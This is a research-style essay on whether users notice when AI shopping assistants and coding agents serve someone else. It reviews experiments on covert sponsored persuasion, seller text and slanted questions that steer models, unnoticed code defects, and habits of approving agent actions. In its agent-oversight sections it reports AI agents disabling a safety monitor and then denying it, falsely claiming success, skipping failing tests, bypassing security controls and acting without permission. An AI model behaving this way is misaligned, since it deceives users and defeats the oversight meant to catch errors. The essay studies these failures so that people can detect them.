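Their comparison favours delegation partly because it assumes that the agent knows each customer's preferences perfectly, ignores the shop's profits, and never makes a mistake. It also assumes that a customer who only approves the agent's choice judges that choice without distortion. If the agent favoured a sponsor, the customer would lose the chance to compare products, even if they might have compared them badly. In the model, the shop earns at least as much from the agent as from the assistant, which is another reason to worry about who decides.

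A better-designed assistant could prevent the traveller's mistake by allowing for the distortion when it draws up the shortlist. If it showed the late flight at £138 beside the early one at £93, the traveller would choose the late flight. This would mean leaving out the second-best flight and showing a worse one in its place. An assistant that earned a commission on the late flight could make the same substitution, and the traveller would see the same two fares.

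## Can users tell when a recommendation serves someone else?

A traveller who sees a late flight at £138 beside an early one at £93 can't tell from the fares whether the assistant chose that pair to help them or to earn a commission. They might still find a clue in how the assistant ranks and describes the flights. A few experiments have tested this by promoting products to people and then asking what they noticed. The largest is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which people chose e-books.

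### Slanted rankings and explanations

This kind of promotion is older than chatbots. Search engines have long mixed paid results with unpaid ones, and Salvi and colleagues cite 2018 research that found many users struggle to identify the ads.

Descriptions can steer people too. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) had 129 people choose repeatedly from three films. The researchers first asked about each person's tastes so they could offer a film that was probably a good match, a middling one and a poor one. In the balanced version, each film came with two favourable and two unfavourable comments drawn from real reviews. In the slanted versions, one film had three or four comments of the same kind.

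People chose the poor match 32% of the time when all the descriptions were balanced, 38% when its description was slanted in its favour, and 21% when the slant was against it. A favourable slant raised the middling film's share from 28% to 42%. The margins of error were 7 to 9 percentage points, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The comments came from reviews, so someone looking for invented claims wouldn't have found any. Balog and colleagues measured what people chose but not whether they noticed the slant.

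An AI assistant can slant information even when it has no sponsor. MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* describes UC San Diego research in which language models changed the framing or sentiment of the original text in 26% of their summaries.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, studied whether people notice ads in a chatbot's answers. Their 179 participants used a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. People struggled to detect the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they knew about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. One of 48 people surveyed for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) said that people often fail to notice hidden advertisements because they trust AI.

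### The e-book experiment

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive. The software randomly designated one in five of the books they saw as "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

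One group used an ordinary search page that showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that looked up five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the choice of model made no significant difference. The table shows what each group used and how people in it responded.

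| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same without labels, and with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

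The detection score combines answers to two questions from a survey after the task. The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias or promotion, and asked those who said yes which books the system had favoured. A person's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of people reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9%. The score is low mainly because most people didn't notice the bias. Those who did could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

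The score doesn't measure detectability, because it leaves out false alarms. No group used a chatbot without any promotion, so the experiment can't show how often people would wrongly suspect one. For the neutral chatbot, which comes closest, dividing the score by the accuracy of the people who reported bias (37.6%) implies that about 10% of users reported it. If we treat that as the false-alarm rate, *d′* is about 0.5 for the persuasive chatbot and 0.25 for the one that hid its persuasion, where 14.6% of people reported bias. These estimates are rough, but they are far below the *d′* of 2.5 that the traveller was aiming for by counting bookings.

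The survey may also have overstated how well people detect bias, because participants didn't have to raise the subject themselves, and being asked about bias prompts people to look back for it.

### What there was to notice

Detection was lowest on the search page, even though it showed the most books at once, so a longer list evidently didn't reveal the steering by itself. But there was very little steering to detect, because people chose sponsored books only slightly more often than chance would predict, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Someone who overlooked the two promoted books at the top of the page was usually no worse off.

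The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of options, because the search page and the chatbot differed in other ways. A cleaner test would have the same persuasive chatbot show ten books, then three, then one. Comparing the two unlabelled chatbots that weren't told to hide anything is more informative, since both looked up five books at a time and put the sponsored one first. Instructions to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. For at least 34 people in 100, then, the persuasion changed whether they chose a sponsored book, but only 22 in 100 reported any bias.

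Salvi and colleagues also analysed how the chatbot persuaded people. When it described sponsored books, it used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often than for other books, and linked them to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. It was 55 points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to the other books, and 42 points more likely to describe them flatly, without giving a reason to read them.

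These two ways of belittling the alternatives predicted people's choices better than any form of praise did. This is a correlation, because the chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation, and some conversations may have encouraged both the tactics and the choice. Still, it suggests that the clue to the steering was often the contrast between descriptions, such as 150 enthusiastic words about one book and a single dull sentence about another. An assistant that presented only the sponsored book would remove that contrast, but it also couldn't disparage the other books.

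Checking facts would have caught little of this. Demonstrably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books.

The instructions to hide the persuasion shrank the gap in flat descriptions from 42 points to 8, and the gap in caveats from 55 to 38. Sponsored books lost much of their advantage as a result, which is mildly encouraging because it means that hiding the steering made it less effective. But their rate of 40.7% was still about twice that expected by chance.

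Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to look up the books on the web, but people outside the laboratory can check a recommendation elsewhere. A traveller, for example, can look up a fare on the airline's own site. Users can also change what the assistant shows. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, most of 23 models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) followed up by testing four requests that a user could add. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

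These tests didn't involve human users, so they show that the models respond to such a request, but not whether people think of making it. One advantage of the request is that travellers don't have to suspect anything first, because they could ask for a table every time out of habit.

### What people did when they learned the truth

The definition of misalignment depends on what a user would want on reflection, and Salvi and colleagues gave people some chance to reflect. After the task, they offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. About 35% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let people decide again.

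The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, which could easily be chance. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by about 5 points with each of the three persuasive ones. Since only about 35% of people had kept their book initially, a 5-point fall means roughly one in seven of them changed their mind.

This is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, people may have given up the book because they resented the manipulation, rather than because they thought less of the book. Salvi and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. Second, the choice was between the book and a dollar, so someone who kept a sponsored thriller showed only that it was worth more than a dollar to them. They might have liked another thriller much better. The equivalent test for the traveller would be a choice between keeping the £140 ticket and cancelling the trip,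 but they need to know whether they would have preferred the £120 flight.

### Labels and warnings

The labels and warning in the e-book experiment told people about steering they might not have noticed for themselves, but didn't significantly reduce the share who chose a sponsored book.

That doesn't prove that labels are useless, because the labelled group took part in a separate study a few weeks after the unlabelled one, and the margin of error is wide. Based on the reported standard errors, the true effect could range from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. But even a 12-point reduction would remove only about a third of the persuasion's effect.

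The detection score of 35.1% in this group is more surprising, because people could have got a perfect score by reading the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the question of whether the chatbot was biased. Some may also have thought that open advertising doesn't count as bias. When people made their second decision about the dollar, after the explanation at the end, the share who kept the book still fell by 5 points. This supports the idea that they hadn't grasped what the labels meant, since they seem to have learned something new from the explanation.

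More explicit disclosure can work better, at least in politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, modelled on the European Union's design. The third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order not to reveal its goal.

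| Disclosure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" labels and a warning, for books | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% |
| "AI-generated" label, for policies | Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 | 13.1 points |
| The same label plus the chatbot's instructions, for policies | Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 | 6.3 points |

Nearly everyone in all three groups knew they had been talking to an AI, so the "AI-generated" label probably failed because it added no new information. The instructions did add information, and people who read them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

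It isn't clear why this worked so much better than the warning about sponsored books. Readers who got that warning also knew the chatbot would promote something, but not how. A "Sponsored" label marks one book and doesn't alert readers to the caveats attached to the other four, whereas the quoted instructions give them reason to doubt everything the chatbot says. People may also be more wary of political campaigners than of booksellers. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of disclosure in a shop.

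A general warning may be too weak even when it is accurate. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners on a chatbot that flatters its users. One banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The labels changed what the 2,610 participants thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

A warning can make people resist a chatbot without helping them recognise a biased one. If every assistant carried the same warning, users would become more suspicious of all of them, but their ability to tell biased assistants from unbiased ones (*d′*) would not change. To improve that ability, a disclosure must appear only on the biased assistants. This depends on companies reporting their instructions honestly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to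 audit.

Even honest disclosure would miss some steering, because sellers can influence an AI shopping assistant without paying its owner. They can do this by adding a sentence to a product's description, such as a claim that it is a bestseller. Buecheler and colleagues tested how much more a product could cost before a model stopped preferring it to an equivalent one without the added sentence. Six of these sentences looked about equally powerful when prices were equal, each winning at least 95% of choices, but the extra price that cancelled their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The strongest might lead an assistant to recommend a £120 hotel room over an equally good one at £100, with no "Sponsored" label because nobody had paid the assistant's owner.

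### Steering by question

An assistant can also steer people before it shows them any options. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* tested this in September 2026 with simulated shoppers. One model asked a shopper a question about their preferences, and another recommended one of two products based on the answer. The second model wasn't given information about which product was sponsored.

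In one example, an assistant tries to sell headphones B rather than headphones A. B scores 10 for comfort and A scores 4. Both score 6 for battery life. On a third feature, A scores 9 and B scores 4. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A shopper who cares mostly about comfort will truthfully say comfort. A shopper who cares mostly about the third feature will truthfully give the same answer if comfort matters more to them than battery life. Both get headphones B, which suit the first shopper but not the second.

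The main test had 40 cases. After a neutral question, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40% of the time, which was also how often that product was best for the shopper. This rate didn't change when the questioner was told that the platform would benefit from one product but was also told to stay helpful. When the questioner was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the rate rose to 70%. All 12 changed recommendations left the shopper worse off.

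Another model then judged a sample of 20 conversations that began with a slanted question. It found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. But when asked whether the question had covered the real trade-off between the products, it answered no in all 20 cases.

The shoppers were a few lines of code with fixed preferences and answered exactly what was asked, whereas a real person might reply that they care more about the sound. The results show that this kind of steering is possible, but they don't measure how well it works on people. The mild instruction had no detectable effect, which gives no reason to think that models steer users this way whenever a company would profit from it.

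Suppose the assistant asks the traveller only whether they would rather have a convenient departure time or a window seat, and they choose the time. Even a full list of fares may not then reveal the steering, as with the remark about morning arrivals. The traveller would do better to ask why the assistant hadn't mentioned price.

### Rejected suggestions

People who shop with AI, however, seem quite willing to reject its suggestions. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026), a news report from November 2026, says that shoppers reject about six in ten of the products AI shopping assistants suggest. The report's summary attributes this figure only to "new research", and the original study is hard to identify. Without it, we can't tell whether the researchers counted only explicit refusals or every suggestion that people didn't buy.

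The two counts could differ a great deal. *Straight to the Product* (2026) tracked whether people who saw an assistant name a product at a particular shop then visited a page showing the product at that shop. People who didn't visit hadn't necessarily rejected the suggestion, because they may have gone to another shop, put off the decision or only been curious. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined logs of 67 real exchanges about buying something. The assistant offered options or similar guidance in 52 of them, but the logs seldom recorded what the person decided.

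Surveys suggest that people reject recommendations that obviously don't fit. In Nosto's *Two-thirds of shoppers now open to using AI assistants*, 69% of people who had received irrelevant suggestions said they had given up on an AI assistant and searched elsewhere. Nosto sells shopping software, so it has an interest in the result, but the behaviour is easy to believe.

Even if the figure of six in ten were reliable, it wouldn't show that people can detect bias, because a traveller can reject a flight without judging the assistant that suggested it. Suppose travellers turn down 60% of the flights that an aligned assistant suggests, because it is still learning what they like, and 60% of those from a misaligned one. Their refusals then wouldn't help to tell the two assistants apart, even when pooled across many users. The e-book experiment suggests this could happen, because people kept their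 books at similar rates whether or not the chatbot had persuaded them.

People can still protect themselves by refusing bad suggestions. A traveller who won't fly before eight in the morning won't end up on the 5.50, even if a sponsor is paying the assistant to promote it. But the assistant can still steer them among the flights they find acceptable, and a sensible sponsor would focus on those.

Steering can even lead a user to decide against buying something. EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see* cites a survey in which 50.9% of people who shop with AI had abandoned a purchase after an assistant raised concerns about it. Many of those concerns were probably justified, but the persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment raised concerns mostly about the books it wasn't promoting.

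According to WKBW's *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity but consumer trust still lags*, 86% of people who shop with AI say they verify its recommendations elsewhere before buying. If they do, the e-book experiment may understate how often people would notice steering in ordinary life, depending on what they check. Reading reviews of a recommended hotel, for example, will show whether it is a good hotel, but not whether the assistant passed over a better one.

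Asking a second assistant has a different problem, because unbiased assistants may disagree too. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that the same assistant could recommend different products when asked the same thing again. ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of the websites they displayed for the same query. ChatGPT also stated a personal preference for a product in 79% of its product recommendations, compared with 7% for Gemini. A traveller who asks both may get a confident pick from one and a cautious list of different flights from the other, even if neither company has taken a commission.

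## What do users catch when an agent acts first and reports afterwards?

A shopper who doubts a recommendation can turn it down. Once an agent has acted, the user has only a finished result to check, often alongside a summary the agent wrote. Most research on how well people check such results comes from programming, because software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale and researchers can test whether code is correct.

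### Code that passes its checks

In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could then read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

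The experiment had two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with an error that made the checks fail, and one with a *silent defect*, an error that the checks didn't catch. In a billing task, for example, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from what a gym member owed, but it ignored them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero.

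Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

People who missed a defect were usually confident that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident about the functions where they missed a defect as about the ones they had fixed.

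Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated their checking as more thorough on the one they fixed, and one rated it as less thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time without typing when they fixed the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

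The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects.

| What participants did | First round (36 defects) | Second round (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by this or another route | 10 | 18 |

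Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but much of it was too general to help. In 23 cases, people only made checks such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it, like the students in the space capsule who opened the right readings and overlooked the problem.

The success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions did. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Dissanayake and colleagues think people's checks became better targeted, but only the increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant.

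People may also have just become more suspicious. The experiment included correct code, so it could have shown whether participants started to "fix" code that wasn't broken, but the paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate. Without that rate, we can't calculate *d′* or distinguish greater suspicion from greater skill at finding errors.

### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more carefully. The experiment tested how long such an effect lasts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between.

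This fits the older research on complacency, but the second figure, 9.1%, comes from just six people and is suspiciously low. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in each round fixed 39% of the silent defects. If a failure sharpened people's attention briefly, their success rate should have fallen back only to about 39% afterwards.

The paper's totals also differ by one. It reports a 40% success rate for all silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the successes in the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%. The difference between the groups remained significant after the researchers allowed for task difficulty. They call the finding suggestive, and it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how quickly attention fades.

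### What developers check at work

An experiment can show what people miss, but not what they would normally check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about their own work with coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when most of the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks.

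The developers rarely watched an agent work. They did much of their oversight beforehand, by setting limits on what the agent could do and agreeing a plan with it. Afterwards, they reviewed the results with the help of four shortcuts:

- They treated the agreed plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
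- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the code "looked legit" to them.

Others were stricter, and one approved every line because colleagues would need to know exactly how the code worked to make decisions. Checking this closely takes a lot of effort, partly because an agent asked to fix one problem may change other parts of the code, so the developer has to read it all again. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to this workload rather than laziness.

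That seems fair, but the silent defects in the experiment were the kind that the second shortcut lets through. Tests depend on how well the person or program writing them understands the requirements. A developer suggested that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured the requirements completely, but an agent that writes both the code and the tests may build the same misunderstanding into each.

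### How often people approve

Some agents ask for permission before they act, which gives the user a chance to prevent mistakes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to do this by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented.

If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful user will approve about 97 of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. We can interpret the rate only if we know how many commands people should have refused.

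Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the testers refused harmless commands as often as ordinary users refuse requests, about 3% of the time, their *d′* would be roughly 0.8.

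The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, low stakes would need to have a large effect to explain the gap between 13.6% and the result expected from careful reading.

Experienced users more often let an agent run without manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. People who use an agent that much may have trusted it more from the start, which could explain some of the difference.

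Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts until the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the increase as a sign that people stop approving each step and instead actively monitor the work, intervening when something goes wrong.

Developers' reasons for interrupting suggest that this monitoring works best for obvious problems. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by stopping an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A developer can see that an agent is stuck without examining its choices.

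By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. In August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users on those plans now review fewer actions in advance, so more of their oversight depends on what they notice afterwards.

### Failures that users expect to miss

Agents also disappoint people in ways that no test would catch and that are harder to define than a dangerous command or a faulty function. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studies *agentic delegation failures*, in which an agent departs from the user's expectations of how it should carry out a task. The study excludes cases where the agent wasn't capable enough.

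The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They built a list of failure types by reading posts and using a language model to look for types they had missed. The model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 reports of failures in 4,367 posts. Compared with human labels on a sample, the model was correct for about 95% of the failures it identified but missed about a third of those present.

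The final list has 23 types in seven groups.

| Group | Example | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time or resources | Keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Not following instructions or plans | Departs from a plan the user approved | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Misjudging its authority | Takes a drastic step without asking | 15.7% |
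| Poor social conduct | Agrees with the user despite the evidence | 6.8% |
| Exposing information | Reveals another customer's details | 2.5% |
| Gaming the measure of success | Skips failing tests so that the rest pass | 1.9% |

Departures from the expected course of work, such as an approved plan, made up 11.5% of all reports. That is a problem for developers who treat the plan as a record of what the agent did.

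These shares show what Reddit users complain about, mostly in coding communities, not how often each failure happens. To learn more about frequency, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents. Participants read short scenarios about five types of failure, said whether they had experienced such failures, and rated how serious and noticeable the failures were. Each type received between 14 and 17 ratings.

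People expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite. Failures rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and reporting actions that never happened.

These ratings are predictions, and nobody tested whether people miss these failures more often. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, but they can only report the failures they noticed. Five of 17 people said an agent had bypassed a security control while working for them. The true number could be higher, but we can't tell from the survey by how much.

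Users also have trouble recalling failures without a prompt. Before reading any scenarios, survey participants had to describe a time when an agent let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. A test that pools users' complaints, such as the one for disguised advertisements, would therefore work better if it asked about particular failures instead of waiting for people to volunteer them.

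### When the agent's report is false

Users often read an agent's summary first, and sometimes they read nothing else. About one in ten of the Reddit reports were about an agent that misrepresented what it had done. One user later discovered that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise.

OpenAI disclosed a more serious case in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent assigned to migrate a program removed the program's connection to a safety monitoring system to match a reference version of the code. It then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor". OpenAI suggested the behaviour could be a harmless kind of over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

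Whatever the cause, the user could not rely on the agent's answer, even to a direct question about the monitor. Comparing the old code with the new would presumably have revealed the change. After a less serious failure, one participant in the survey now reads the record of changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. A traveller can likewise check the airline's confirmation and a bank statement, which the assistant didn't write. These show what the assistant bought, but not the alternatives it could have chosen.

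*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that another agent had reviewed and approved their work. At a 2% rate, a developer who runs ten sessions a week would receive a seriously false report about ten times a year, and might not discover any if they read only the summaries.

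### Actions nobody requested

In nearly all the evidence so far, the user had asked the agent to do something. If a traveller asks for the cheapest Friday flight that includes a suitcase, they can compare the ticket with the request, even after the assistant has paid. If the assistant finds a wedding invitation and books a flight without being asked, the traveller has no request to compare the ticket with. They can check that the flight arrives before the wedding, but the assistant, not the traveller, decided that the invitation called for a flight.

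The traveller is also never asked to decide. People judge requests badly when an agent asks them to approve dozens of routine commands, but the users who rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans evidently had views about the larger choices. When an agent books without asking, the traveller first has to notice that there was a choice. The confirmation may arrive while they are at work, and objecting now means undoing the booking instead of declining it.

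Everything the traveller knows about the choice may come from the assistant. A message such as "I've booked your flight for Ana's wedding" is accurate, but it makes the booking seem like the natural response to the invitation.

An assistant that acts unasked also chooses when to act, and users may not notice when it chooses not to. Suppose an assistant watches for price cuts and claims refunds on things the user has already bought. It claims them from every shop except one that pays the assistant's maker a commission. The user sees a list of successful refunds and is pleased. If they had asked for a refund from that shop, they would have noticed when nothing happened. Because they didn't ask, they see no sign that a refund is missing. Even a truthful and complete log of the assistant's actions might not help, because it would leave out the refunds the assistant could have claimed but didn't.

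The closest evidence on actions nobody requested comes from two types of failure reported on Reddit: work outside the scope of the task (7.5% of reports) and consequential actions without permission (4.2%). But these users had generally given the agent some task, so they could see that it had gone too far. None of these studies tested how often people catch a misaligned choice that nobody requested. They would plausibly catch fewer, because they have less to compare the choice with, but the size of the difference is unknown.

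### Errors and misalignment

Researchers planted the silent defects and dangerous commands, and these errors didn't favour anything in particular. A misaligned agent might make no such errors. Suppose developers ask an agent to add payments to their websites, and it always chooses a company that pays a commission, although a cheaper one would work as well. The code runs, the tests pass, and the agent follows its plan and describes its work truthfully. All four of the developers' shortcuts would lead them to approve the work.

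The percentages therefore don't carry over to misalignment, and might not even carry over to errors in ordinary work. In the programming experiment, two of every three functions were faulty, and participants learned their results halfway through, which probably made them more alert than usual. But one participant felt the tasks were unimportant and said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been high.

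The way checking failed is more likely to carry over. To find a silent defect by testing, participants had to think of something specific that could be wrong, produce evidence about it and interpret that evidence correctly. A traveller who asks the assistant whether the ticket is a good one is making the kind of general check that rarely helped the programmers. Asking for the price of every direct flight that day is closer to a useful test, provided the answer is accurate. Feeling sure should not reassure the traveller much, because the programmers felt sure too.

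The failures reported on Reddit are closer to misalignment, because the users judged the agents against what they wanted rather than against a test. But each report describes one incident, and people who review work one task at a time may not connect similar incidents. A developer who notices that the agent has chosen an expensive payment company will probably replace it and move on. They would discover that the agent favours that company only if they remembered the correction when it made the same choice on later tasks.

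## Does delegation change the standard by which users judge the assistant?

To notice misalignment, users need a standard to judge the assistant by, as well as evidence and attention. A developer who notices that an agent has chosen an expensive payment company, for example, must know roughly what such a service costs. Many of the experiments so far gave participants a standard. The students in the space capsule had learned to recognise the faults, and the programmers knew what each function was supposed to do. A traveller has to rely on their own standard, and may have developed much of it by making the comparisons that an assistant now makes for them.

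### Preferences formed by comparing

The traveller may not yet know what a later start is worth to them when they choose a flight. Psychologists who study *constructed preferences* argue that people often work out what they want while they are choosing, so the result depends partly on the options in front of them and on how someone asks the question. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a classic experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and they explained this by differences they thought they saw, without mentioning the position.

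A traveller who sees a £95 flight at 5.50 beside a £140 flight at 10.15 has to decide, perhaps for the first time, whether the later start is worth £45. A traveller shown only the £140 flight doesn't face that question, and may have nothing to compare the flight with except a vague sense that £140 is a normal price. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) notes that a range of options can help people recognise what they want, including things they hadn't realised they wanted, and that people may not realise there is a choice if it always goes the same way. If the assistant books a late flight every time, the traveller may stop thinking of the departure time as something to decide.

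Some preferences, such as a hatred of early mornings, don't depend on comparing options. The worry is about the many weaker preferences that do, such as how much a user values an extra hour in bed.

### Choice blindness

If people form preferences as they choose, they may not hold them very firmly afterwards. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the person the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

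People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once, and at most 26% by any measure, including what they said afterwards. They noticed no more often when the two faces looked very different. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

People explained the choices they hadn't made as confidently, and in as much detail, as the ones they had. Some gave reasons that fitted only the photograph they hadn't chosen, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn, because the woman they had chosen was smiling, so they evidently remembered something of their original preference even though they didn't object to the swap.

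Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, repeated the trick with 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, then sampled what was supposedly the same one again and explained their choice. Each jar had a lid at each end and a different product in each half, so the experimenter could secretly swap the products by turning the jars over. Shoppers noticed about 14% of the swaps immediately, and about a third when all forms of detection were counted. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed fewer than half.

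Hall and colleagues promised some shoppers the product they chose as a gift, expecting them to pay more attention. The promise made no difference to detection for jam, and for tea it lowered detection from 46% to 20%. The researchers suspect that the shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed more than they had.

Later experiments found similar effects, but detection rates vary. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers, and they caught only 9% of 200 swaps. People in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found that warnings helped people notice swaps sooner but not more often.

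Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) present the main challenge in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They asked whether people notice swaps but keep quiet. They ran two computer experiments, one with colour photographs and one with black-and-white faces. Afterwards they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs.

| What people chose | Swaps noticed at once | Swaps noticed at any point |
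|---|---|---|
| Faces (Johansson and colleagues) | 13% | 26% at most |
| Jam (Hall and colleagues) | 14% | 33% |
| Tea (Hall and colleagues) | 14% | 32% |
| Identification decisions (*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*) | 19% | 61% |
| Colour photographs (Grassi and colleagues) | 56% | 92% |
| Faces (Grassi and colleagues) | 60% | 72% |

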